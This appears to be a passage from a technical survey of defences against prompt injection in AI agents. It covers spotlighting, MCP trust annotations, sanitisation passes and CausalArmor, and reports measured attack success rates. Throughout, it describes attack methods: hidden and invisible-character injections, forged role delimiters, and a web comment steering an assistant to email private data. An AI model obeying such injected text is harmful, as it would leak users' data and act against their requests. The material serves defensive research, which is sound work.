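Marking seems least dependable when an injection resembles the document around it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested this with 90 attacks per model. With spotlighting, successful attacks fell from 13 to 6 on a Claude Haiku model and from 19 to 18 on a Gemini model, but rose from 20 to 21 on a Llama model. According to *PARSE* (2026), spotlighting works against injections with obvious wording but gives no signal when the injection mimics the document's content. On the museum page, the same tags correctly mark both the opening hours and a false notice as coming from the website, so they don't help the model tell which to use and which to disregard.

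These studies differ in their models, attacks and instructions, so it's hard to say why delimiters helped so much in one and so little in others. The reminder after each piece of outside text is a plausible reason for the better result in *INFUSE*. The three larger studies, by Nguyen, Dhouib and Lee and their colleagues, tested fixed delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, so their results are weak evidence about datamarking or encoding on current models.

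The first two of those studies also used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Defences tend to lose most of their reported protection when testers adapt their attacks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found for spotlighting and other defences.

### Spotlighting at Microsoft

In July 2025, Microsoft listed spotlighting, which its researchers introduced, among the defences it uses internally and offers to customers, and specified a randomised string for the delimiting form. The company calls spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Where possible, Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It therefore designs its products assuming that some injections will get through, for instance by blocking known ways of sending data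 out and requiring the user's approval for some actions.

Customers can turn on spotlighting in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's documentation lists it as a preview feature that is off by default and available only for models used through the Chat Completions interface. This version uses base64 encoding. Microsoft does not charge separately for it, but encoded text takes up more tokens, which can raise the cost of a request or push a large document over the model's input limit. Models also occasionally mention the encoding in their answers, even when it is irrelevant to the user's question.

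When Microsoft announced the preview, it cited the 2024 finding that spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. It also said spotlighting could detect malicious instructions and block them before they reach the model. The product documentation more modestly describes spotlighting as a way to encode the document so that the model will treat it as less trustworthy, adding a layer of defence beyond the standard detection of attacks in documents. A developer who read only the announcement could easily expect too much from spotlighting.

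### Are marker tags architectural?

A protection is architectural if it comes from how a system's parts fit together and works whichever model the host uses. Marker tags might appear to qualify, because ordinary code adds them to every page in the same way and no model has to recognise an attack first.

If the server adds the marker tags correctly and nobody can forge them, the host can rely on everything inside them having come from the museum's website, whatever a comment claims about its own origin. This improves on Fetch's single string, in which the server's note and the visitor's comment look alike.

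The protection is less certain, because the comment still arrives with every word intact. Marking a page would leave payload fidelity and semantic expressiveness, two of the four axes that Zhang and colleagues use to score exposure, as high as before.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the point with a computer-checked proof. It treats marking as an injective function, which means that two different texts never produce the same marked text. Adding tags, interleaving symbols and encoding can all work this way, because they don't lose any of the original. The argument then runs as follows:

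1. Take any model, A, that reacts to the raw comment in some way, such as by sending private data to the attacker.
2. Since marking loses nothing, the raw comment can always be recovered from the marked version.
3. There is therefore a possible model, B, that reacts to the marked comment exactly as A reacts to the raw one.
4. An application that uses B will leak the data despite the marking, and this is true for every injective marking, however elaborate or random.

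The same application is secure, in the paper's sense, when it uses a model that follows no instructions inside the marks. Only the model has changed, so the security depends on an assumption about the model.

The proof doesn't show that any real model behaves like B. A company might train a model that respects marks almost perfectly, and marking would then work very well in practice. But in the 2026 tests, the same kind of marking halved the success rate of attacks on one model and didn't reduce it for another.

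By contrast, a museum tool that returns only the opening time is not injective, because many pages with different comments would produce the same result, 10:00. The comment can't be recovered from that result, so step 2 fails. The protection comes from discarding the attacker's text, which marker tags are designed to preserve.

Hines and colleagues recognised this limit and compared spotlighting to telephone networks that sent control signals at different frequencies from callers' voices. This prevented accidental interference, but some callers imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. The lasting remedy was a separate channel for control signals. Like Willison, the researchers saw no straightforward way to add such a channel to current language models. They also admitted that "we lack a clear understanding of why spotlighting actually helps".

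### Why use them anyway?

Despite all of this, a developer could still have good reasons to use markers. Delimiters add only a short string at each end of a page and a sentence or two of instructions, and they require no second model or retraining. *PARSE* calls spotlighting "zero-cost". That's too generous, given how much task completion fell for Gemma 3 12B in *INFUSE*, but some other models did as well or better with markers. A developer can measure the effect by running the assistant's ordinary tasks with and without them.

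Markers also give model developers something to train on, since a model can hardly learn to treat outside text differently if nothing marks which text is from outside. Dhouib and colleagues tested SecAlign++, a training method that adds a dedicated role for untrusted content to a model's conversation format. During training, the model sees injections in that role and learns to prefer answers that ignore them. On AgentDojo, this reduced Gemma 4 12B's attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.1%, whereas ordinary delimiters had raised it. The test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the new role and how much from the training.

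Nguyen and colleagues had similar results with Meta-SecAlign, a pair of models from the same line of research. Attack success rates were 55% lower for the smaller model and 74% lower for the larger one than for the Llama models they were built on.

Training a model to distrust everything inside a boundary can make it less useful. With SecAlign++, Gemma's benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 84.5% to 77.3%. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password, and the service emailed a verification code. The original model read the code and finished the task. The trained model could also have read the email, but it stopped and asked the user for the code.

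Outside text often contains directions that an assistant should follow on the user's behalf, so a rule against obeying anything inside the tags is too strict for some tasks. *RAISED* trains a model to respond to a page with an injection as it would to the same page without one. With this method, attacks on Gemma succeeded 1.0% of the time, and its benign utility was 83.5%.

Finally, ordinary code can use the origin of text without relying on the model. Suppose the assistant reads the museum page and then tries to send an email. The host could check whether the recipient's address appeared only in the marked text and, if so, ask the user to confirm. The host has to keep its own record of where each piece of text came from, perhaps using labels in the protocol, because the model may repeat an address without its tags. This simple check would miss some attacks, but it could stop the email even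 if the model had ignored the tags.

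## Trust labels in the Model Context Protocol

The model has to interpret a marker tag, but the host's code can act on a label in a separate field beside the text, regardless of how the model interprets the page.

A separate field is also harder to forge, because the server's code fills it in, and someone who can only write on the page can't control that code.

### openWorldHint

MCP gained its first labels of this kind in March 2025. They are called tool annotations, and a server can use them to describe how a tool behaves. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, reviewed their first year. Apart from a display name, there are four annotations, all optional:

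| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

The definition of the museum tool might include these lines:

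```json
{
  "name": "read_museum_page",
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": true }
}
```

The first three annotations mainly help a host decide whether to ask the user before it runs a tool. `openWorldHint` also matters after the tool runs, because a tool that reaches the web may return text written by strangers. The Model Context Protocol blog post suggests that a host could examine that output more closely.

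`openWorldHint` is a crude warning about outside text. One tool might return the museum page with its comments, and another only the opening time. An honest developer would probably mark both as open-world because they read the same website, but only the first can deliver an instruction. Dumbris (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations* that the field also combines two risks, reading untrusted text and sending data out. A proposed `egressHint` would cover the second separately.

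The meaning of "outside" also depends on where the server runs. A company might honestly mark its customer support tool as closed-world because the tickets are in its own database, but the label would be misleading because customers wrote them.

In March 2026, Dumbris described four uses of annotations. Claude Code ran read-only tools in parallel, ChatGPT's developer mode displayed tools as "READ" or "WRITE", VS Code skipped confirmation for read-only tools, and GitHub's server offered a read-only mode. All four relied on `readOnlyHint`, so none addressed outside text.

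### Why the maintainers call them hints

The server's developer writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol checks that they are true. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

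The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Under the specification, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# library, advises clients never to rely on annotations from untrusted servers when making decisions about using tools.

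This makes `openWorldHint` of little use. The host should assume that a tool on an untrusted server can return outside text, even if the server sets the field to false, because the host can't rely on that value. The field gives the host new information only when a trusted server sets it to false. A fetch server that labels its tools accurately should set it to true, which is already the default.

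Hungerford and her co-authors don't present annotations as a guarantee. If a tool must not be able to leak data, they recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

### Labels on individual results

A tool annotation is the same for every page the tool reads. SEP-1913, a draft by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to individual tool results. SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the formal route for major changes to MCP.

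Morrow, who uses the name SamMorrowDrums on GitHub, summarised the labels in *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a change linked to a companion proposal. They would include `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint`, `openWorldHint`, `maliciousActivityHint` and `attribution`. The companion proposal would let a host ask for a tool's annotations for particular arguments before calling it. A fetch server could then return different annotations for a page on the company's own site and a page on the open web.

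The current specification allows annotations on the items in a tool result, but they cover only the intended audience, priority and modification time. SEP-1913 would add trust labels, including separate labels for each item in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. A museum server could then label its opening hours and visitor comments differently. To do the same for a web page, Fetch would have to return the page as several items instead of a single text item, and it would need some way to distinguish the parts.

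The proposal also has rules for combining labels as a conversation continues. As Dumbris describes them, sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false label stays true once any result sets it to true, and attributions accumulate. The updated sensitivity is the higher of the current level and the new result's level.

Suppose the assistant reads the museum page, then the user's private calendar, then a temperature from a trusted weather service:

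| After reading | Open-world | Private | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum page | True | False | Low |
| User's calendar | True | True | High |
| Temperature | True | True | High |

If the assistant now tries to send an email, the host has labels showing that the conversation contains both private data and text from strangers. One rule suggested in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* (gyorgy) is to keep data marked private away from tools marked open-world. To apply this rule, the host would need labels on the email tool as well as on the results.

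Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The MCP blog post's example is a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that could run code. No single server could have identified that combination, because MCP servers can't inspect one another. The host can identify it, but only if it records what each server contributes.

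Labels that never reset could become a nuisance. If the user looked up the museum's hours in the morning and continued the same conversation that afternoon, the open-world label would still apply. If the host then asked for confirmation before every email, users would soon click "yes" out of habit. Asking only when the private label is also set would mean fewer prompts, but it would depend on servers labelling private data correctly.

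The host would also have to keep the running total itself, because Model Context Protocol (2026) removed protocol-level sessions in July 2026 and each request now stands alone. That needn't be an obstacle, since the host already holds the whole conversation and SEP-1913 includes labels on requests that could carry this information to a server.

### Is SEP-1913 part of MCP?

SEP-1913 had not become part of MCP by early December 2026. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether tool responses should have annotations. According to MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a draft has a sponsor and is under informal review. Formal review and acceptance come later.

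In late November, the Model Context Protocol's index listed only accepted and final proposals, and SEP-1913 was not among them. It may still be a draft, or it may have been withdrawn. The working version of the next specification had no trust labels for results.

The maintainers plan to publish that specification on 30 March 2027. Under the timetable in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), proposals must normally be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January. SEP-1913 is therefore unlikely to be included.

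In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the contributor kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library that can write the labels, combine them and apply a host's rules. The maintainers had not merged it by April 2026. Its tests check that these functions work but don't measure how often the labels stop an attack.

### What the specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification, released in July 2026, briefly lists security requirements for tools. Servers MUST "Sanitize tool outputs", while clients SHOULD "Validate tool results before passing to LLM". In technical standards, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. The working draft of the next version has the same wording.

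Neither line specifies what a developer should remove or check. Fetch's conversion of a web page to Markdown might loosely count as sanitisation, even though an injected instruction can survive it intact. Since explicit defences were rare in the code that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, many developers either don't know about the requirement or interpret it very generously.

The specification's validation rules are clearer for structured content. A server that publishes a description of its fields must follow it, and clients should check that it has. But the `conditions` field in the specification's weather example accepts any string, so a sentence telling the model to send an email would pass the check, just as "Partly cloudy" would.

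### Syed's Internet-Draft

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a class of vulnerability called "Prompt Injection Surface Exposure", in which tools return external content to a model without sanitising it, so that whoever controls the content can inject instructions. As with the criterion used by Zhang and colleagues, a server can meet this definition regardless of which model reads its output.

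The MCP specification does define normative security requirements, which an implementation must meet to conform. One of them, though vague, is "Sanitize tool outputs". Syed is therefore wrong to write that the specification "does not define" such requirements. The July specification came out after Syed's draft, but Dumbris had already quoted the MUST rule about untrusted annotations in March. By May, the maintainers had also approved a proposal titled "MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation".

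A fairer complaint would be that the MCP wording lacks the detail a tester would need to tell whether a particular server has sanitised its output well enough. Syed's draft, by contrast, gives precise rules for checking the network addresses that a server may contact. But its list of measures for server developers doesn't include sanitising output, so it is less demanding than MCP on prompt injection.

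The draft mainly advises operators, the people who deploy these systems, to treat any server that handles externally controlled content as exposed and to limit what it can do. This is good advice because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a hostile page. But the draft offers little evidence about injection itself. The public bug reports it cites all concern servers that attackers could direct to internal network addresses, including a server in MCP's own repository.

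An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Syed's draft was an individual submission that no working group had adopted, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026. It appears to have no successor. One of its recommendations became outdated in July, when MCP removed the opening handshake that Syed wanted servers to enforce.

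### An honest server and a dishonest one

If SEP-1913 were adopted, an honest server that fetched the museum page with a hostile comment on it would label the result open-world because of where it came from. The server wouldn't need to notice the attack, and it would give a harmless page the same label. A dishonest server could write the hostile text itself and label it closed-world.

The outcome depends on how the host uses the labels. In every row of the table below except the first, the host has a rule to ask the user before sending an email if the conversation contains outside text.

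| What the host does | Honest server, hostile page | Dishonest server, false label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the labels | The email can go out unchecked | The email can go out unchecked |
| Believes every server's labels | The host asks the user | The email can go out unchecked |
| Believes only trusted servers and treats everything else as outside text | The host asks the user | The host asks the user |

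The labels help with the honest server. With the dishonest one, the protection in the last row exists because the host does not trust the label. A host that treated all results as outside text would be just as safe in both cases without SEP-1913, but it would ask for confirmation more often. Truthful labels from trusted servers would let it skip some of those confirmations.

In gyorgy's view, annotations improve the user interface but don't provide security, because they can't expose a server that labels content falsely. They can't, but this view is too dismissive of labels from honest servers. If the host has good reason to trust a fetch server, the server's label can trigger a check that a stranger's comment can't turn off. The person who confirms the email could still make a mistake, and the label doesn't prevent false opening hours in the assistant's answer.

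Trust labels work only if the host first decides which servers to trust, and many hosts barely do. According to the MCP blog post, most clients treat a user's decision to install a server as sufficient evidence of trust. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) argues that MCP standardises the exchange of messages but not trust, and proposes that the host admit each server explicitly and limit the tools it may use. This could help keep out dishonest servers, but an admitted server can still relay untrustworthy comments from the museum's visitors.

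The host also has to keep the labels after it turns the result into text for the model, and it needs a rule that links them to particular actions. If it copies only the page into the context and discards the other fields, the model receives the comment exactly as it would have without the labels, and the host has no labels to check when the model generates a call to send the email.

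## Sanitisation passes

A sanitisation pass alters the text of the museum page before the model reads it, whereas trust labels leave the text unchanged. If the pass deletes the comment, the protection does not depend on which model the host runs.

The MCP specification requires sanitisation, but few of the tools that Zhang and colleagues reviewed had any. The word itself is part of the trouble, because it covers four operations that do very different things:

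| Operation | What it removes | What still reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden content | Text a human visitor wouldn't see, including invisible characters | Everything visible on the page |
| Escaping delimiters | Exact character sequences that could imitate a boundary or a new speaker | All of the wording |
| Filtering by pattern | Passages that match a list of known phrases or forms | Any wording that isn't on the list |
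| Rewriting by a model | Whatever the model recognises as an instruction | Whatever it misses or repeats |

Neither removing hidden content nor escaping delimiters changes an instruction written in plain, visible text. For example, if a visitor to a web page writes a request below the opening hours for the assistant to send an email, the assistant receives that request unchanged.

### Hidden content

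Most known injections on the web are not meant for human readers. In the full collection studied by Khodayari and colleagues, about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Styling hid many of the others.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several ways of hiding injected text in a web page, including shrinking it to zero size and adding it by script after the page loads. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text was meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. Unit 42 knew of no case in which this had worked on a real review system.

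A program can delete much of this material without interpreting its meaning. It parses the page's markup and removes code comments and elements hidden by a style rule before extracting the text. It deletes harmless notes from web designers along with attacks. For the content it removes, the protection is the same whichever model reads the page.

Some fetch servers get part of this benefit by accident because they return only the page's text. This leaves out the HTTP headers, the technical lines that a website sends ahead of the page. About 45% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl were in these headers.

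The rule can remove useful text, because websites also hide text for good reasons. The museum might keep its winter hours in a panel that opens when a visitor clicks on it, and a program that deletes hidden elements could delete the answer to the user's question. The program can also miss hidden text, since visibility depends on size, colour, position and scripts, and can't always be determined from the markup alone.

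This kind of cleaning helps most against people who control a page's code. A museum visitor usually controls only the visible wording of a comment. Invisible characters are an exception, because a visitor may be able to paste them in.

### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* covers a block of them called tag characters, which were designed to label the language of a text and now form part of the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. The block has a counterpart for each ordinary letter, so it can spell out a whole sentence. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* traces the use of tag characters in prompt injection to a demonstration by Riley Goodside in January 2024.

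Models' responses to invisible instructions vary widely. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 outputs. Without an explanation of the encoding or a tool for running code, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With only the code tool, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained the encoding, compliance reached 98% to 100% in the worst combinations. Someone who controls only a web page can't add that explanation to the prompt, so Graves treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode.

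The models also differed in which encoding they followed. Across all conditions, Claude Opus 4 obeyed instructions in tag characters 43.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 0.1%. Graves suggests that the companies' different methods of splitting text into tokens may explain this. *Amp Code*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that OpenAI seemed to be the only vendor dealing with these characters in the model or its programming interface. If the interface was removing them, GPT-5.2's low rate is partly the result of OpenAI's own sanitisation pass.

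A fetch server can make these differences irrelevant by deleting the characters first. AWS provides short programs for this and warns that in Java a single pass can leave new tag characters behind, so its Java version repeats until the text stops changing. The main side effect is that a few flag emoji turn into plain black flags. Other invisible characters need more care, because deleting every zero-width character would damage some Indic scripts and combined emoji. Graves therefore recommends targeting the sequences that the encodings use.

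### Escaping, with and without a model

Escaping replaces a character that has a special function with a harmless equivalent. In HTML, `<` opens a tag, so a program writes `&lt;` to display the character itself. A person can still read the text, but the browser no longer treats it as markup.

Chat software also uses special sequences in prompts, called role delimiters, to mark where the developer's, the user's and the assistant's turns begin. If a comment contains a copy of a delimiter, the rest of the comment may look like a new message from the developer. Escaping can alter the copy so that it no longer works as a delimiter.

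In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether a form of escaping designed to protect web pages also protects prompts. Many developers already use this escaping through Handlebars, a program that fills slots in a prepared text. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, supports Handlebars for prompts. Handlebars escapes any text it puts into a slot with two braces, but inserts text raw into a slot with three.

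In the first part of the study, which used no model, Rashidi passed the role delimiters of six formats through the escaping function and checked which came out unchanged.

| Format | What its delimiters are built from | Types of delimiter | Unchanged after escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML | Angle brackets | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 3 | 0 |
| XML-style tags | Angle brackets | 4 | 0 |
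| Llama 2 | Angle brackets or square brackets | 6 | 2 |
| Speaker labels | Colons | 2 | 2 |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | 2 | 2 |

Handlebars escapes six characters that matter in HTML, including angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. Escaping therefore broke every delimiter built from angle brackets and none built from colons or Markdown headings. Any protection this gives prompts is accidental, and the developer gets no warning about which formats it covers.

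Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. Each of 16 scenarios had a developer's instruction containing a secret, an ordinary task such as sorting email, and a slot for an untrusted document. The attack was meant to make the model either abandon its task and print a marker word or reveal the secret. It came in seven forms, one for each format plus an instruction without delimiters. Rashidi tested every combination with the raw and the escaped slot, added control trials without an attack, and ran the whole set three times.

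| Model | Task abandoned, raw | Task abandoned, escaped | Secret revealed, raw | Secret revealed, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only two of these reductions, from 97% to 91% and from 68% to 54%, are statistically significant. The test slightly overstates their significance because it treats three runs of the same prompts as independent.

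The mechanism is clearest in the results for GPT-4o mini. Escaping reduced the success rate of the Llama 3 format from 56% to 12%, that of the Llama 2 format from 33% to 0% and that of XML-style tags from 94% to 75%. Speaker labels succeeded every time with or without escaping, and Markdown headings stayed at 88%. These results are close to those expected from the test without a model.

But the bare instruction succeeded in 88% of trials without escaping and 90% with it. Forging a ChatML turn worked only 15% of the time even without escaping, so this model was far easier to hijack with a bare instruction. Most of the fall from 68% to 54% came from formats that were already less effective than a bare instruction, so escaping would have made little difference to an attacker who could choose the format.

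### Which result applies to the next model?

The results in the table of surviving delimiters depend only on the escaping function and the delimiters' characters, so anyone who repeats the test will get the same results, whatever models are released later. A developer who adopts a new model needs only to look up the delimiters in its format and check whether the function escapes their characters. Another template program may escape different characters, but that is just as easy to check.

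The attack success rates measure how four models responded to the text they received. Another model might ignore forged turns entirely, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, or obey them even when they are escaped, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in every task-hijacking trial with XML-style tags. Developers can't predict which from a model's release date, since GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

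The rates could also change if the same model ran in different software. Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message, so the delimiters reached the model as ordinary text. Some software for running models locally might convert the delimiters into control signals. A forged delimiter would then create a real change of speaker, and escaping would probably matter more than it did in these trials.

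So the lasting result is the narrower one. Sanitisation keeps certain sequences from reaching the model, but that doesn't show that an attack will fail.

Rashidi recommends leaving the escaping on, since it has no downside, and also neutralising the delimiters of the format the application actually uses. Escaping can also support marker tags. If a server escapes every angle bracket in the page and then adds tags made of angle brackets, a comment can't contain an exact copy of the closing tag, even if the visitor who wrote it knows the tag. Stripping every character that might serve as a delimiter is excessive. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that this lowers attack success but greatly reduces utility.

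### Filtering by pattern

A pattern filter is the simplest operation that can catch a visible sentence. It compares the text with a list of phrases or patterns, then deletes, blocks or reports whatever matches. The filter gives the same result for every model, but an attacker can evade it by using wording that isn't on the list.

It also catches innocent text, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Of the 27,860 passages that Khodayari and colleagues matched in Common Crawl, 43% were real injections, so a filter that deleted every match would have removed more innocent passages than injections.

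Deleting instructions can do harm. Unit 42 opens its article by asking AI agents to treat the malicious examples in it as educational and not to follow them. A filter that removes text addressed to AI agents might remove this warning and leave some of the examples.

Real injections are repetitive, which favours filters. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases they confirmed, so a fairly short list would catch most of those cases. However, a search for known phrases can't show how many unfamiliar ones a filter would miss.

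*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a program with more ambitious rules, which delete forged chat turns, text that addresses the assistant about its task, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. A separate check examines each action's destination, such as the recipient of a payment. In tests on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this check kept attack success at zero without any cleaning, so cleaning could not lower it further.

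Under attack, sanitisation did raise the share of tasks the assistant completed, by about ten percentage points in both the messaging and the travel tests, because the model no longer read the text that would have distracted it. The benefit may be smaller against unfamiliar attacks, because one of the filter's rules deletes the template that AgentDojo's standard attack uses in these tests.

A classifier, a model trained on examples to recognise injections, can replace the list. It may catch new wording, but it can also seriously disrupt legitimate tasks. In the same study, one such detector cut the attack success rate from 30.5% to 6.0% but also reduced benign utility from 54.0% to 33.2%, averaged over three models and four groups of tasks.

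### The museum page in fetch-guard

The open-source server fetch-guard combines several of these operations. Its developer, Erodenn, in *Fetch Guard*, describes a sequence of 13 steps. For the museum page, the ones that matter here are:

1. The server downloads the page and deletes elements that style rules hide or place off-screen, along with 26 categories of non-printing characters. It keeps a tally of what it removed.
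2. A library extracts the main text and converts it to Markdown. The server collects the title, description and other metadata separately.
3. The server compares the text with 14 patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It scans again after replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and then decodes any encoded blocks and scans those.
4. If the caller has set a word limit, the server shortens the text.
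5. The server wraps the text in tags containing eight random characters, and returns it with a risk level and a list of matches.

The order of these steps is sensible because the extraction library never receives the elements that the server has deleted, a match counts even if it comes after the cut-off, and shortening the text can't remove the closing tag.

A visible comment in ordinary words would probably match none of the 14 patterns and reach the model inside the random tags. A comment that did match would also reach the model, because the scan only reports matches, so for visible text the host has to act on the warning. A strict setting turns a high-risk match into an error, but the full result remains available. The introduction to Erodenn's documentation is misleading where it lists prompt injection attempts among the things the pipeline strips out.

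Each match reported in the warning includes a 60-character excerpt, so a host that copies the whole result into the context gives the model part of the suspicious text twice. The tags enclose only the body of the page. The title and description come back in separate fields, and a host should treat them as outside text too.

The project has 239 unit tests, which check that the code does what its developer intended. Its documentation reports neither an attack success rate nor benign utility, so readers cannot use it to estimate how many attacks the server would stop or how many useful pages it would spoil.

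### Rewriting by a model

None of fetch-guard's documented steps uses a language model, which could recognise a request even if its wording is not on any list. An application can give the outside text to a second model and ask for a clean version. *VIGIL* (2026) does this with tool descriptions, turning commands into neutral statements about what the tool is for. If the museum page were treated similarly, the visitor's instruction might become a remark that somebody had asked for an email.

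Cleaning every tool result this way takes time, and each rewrite may lose something the user needs. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore cleans only when the assistant is about to take a consequential action and a piece of outside text seems to be the reason.

The developer first lists privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. CausalArmor does nothing until the assistant proposes one. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, then estimates how probable the proposed action is given the whole context. It repeats the estimate with the user's request left out, and again with each tool result left out in turn. The influence of any part X on an action Y is the difference that leaving it out makes:

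```
influence of X = log P(Y | whole context) − log P(Y | context without X)
```

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in Y, so that long and short actions are comparable. It marks a tool result for cleaning when

```
influence of the tool result > influence of the user's request − τ
```

where τ is a margin that the developer sets, normally zero. A higher margin leads to more cleaning, and a very high one means cleaning every tool result whenever the assistant proposes a privileged action.

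Suppose the user asked only for the opening hours, but the assistant proposes a 20-token call to send an email. The small model gives this call a probability of 0.5 with everything present, 0.4 without the user's request and 0.001 without the museum page. The request's influence is log(0.5/0.4)/20, or about 0.01, and the page's is log(0.5/0.001)/20, or about 0.31. Because the page has far more influence than the request, the page goes to the cleaner. If the user had asked for an email to a friend, the call would have been very unlikely without the request, and the page would probably have stayed as it was.

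The cleaner in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its prompt contains the user's request, the name of a tool and the text to clean. The prompt tells the model to remove instructions, commands, hidden text and anything else intended to override the request, keep only the facts relevant to that request, and return only the cleaned text. For the museum page, the ideal output would be the opening hours.

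By this time the assistant has already read the raw page, and cleaning the page doesn't remove what the assistant has written about it in its own reasoning. In one test, a landlord's notice contained a false claim that the file was only a preview and that the reader had to pay to see the rest. The cleaner deleted the claim, but the assistant had already repeated it in its reasoning and made the payment anyway. Before the assistant decides again, CausalArmor therefore also blanks out the reasoning that followed the marked text. Without this step, the average attack success rate was 1.75% instead of 0.29%.

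A fetch server that cleans a page before returning it avoids that problem. But the server doesn't have access to the conversation or the proposed action, so a test like CausalArmor's has to run in the host.

### Security, utility and time

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three attack templates. They compared it with PromptArmor, which has a model clean every tool result. The table gives the highest attack success rate among the three templates and the time taken on ordinary tasks relative to an undefended assistant.

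| Assistant's model | Defence | Highest attack success | Benign utility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 32.5% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.6% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.6% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 19.0% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 0.0% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.5% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 8.9% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
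| | PromptArmor | 0.3% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

Both cleaners stopped nearly all of these attacks, CausalArmor with less delay and less damage to ordinary work. Kim and colleagues claim that it preserves utility, which is a bit generous, since the two stronger models completed six or seven percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. That loss occurs every day, while attacks are rare. It could easily be worth accepting for an assistant that makes payments, but much less so for one that drafts notes.

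They also used DoomArena, a harder test in which an attacking model reads the conversation and alters a shop's product catalogue in response. Attack success against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and ordinary tasks took 38% longer. This attacker adapted to the conversation, which is different from searching for text that gets past the cleaner or the small model.

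Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

```
P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)
```

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the assistant prefers the right action when the outside text is absent, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.2%. But the derivation assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the cleaner has worked, so it shows how much a working cleaner helps but not whether the cleaner will work on new text.

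CausalArmor is designed to clean content only when the assistant proposes a privileged action. It therefore also misses cases where a comment gives false opening hours and the assistant merely repeats them.

### Can the attack fool the cleaner?

The cleaner is also a language model and reads the hostile text in full, so a comment that works on the assistant may also work on the cleaner. The developer would then have only moved the problem one model earlier.

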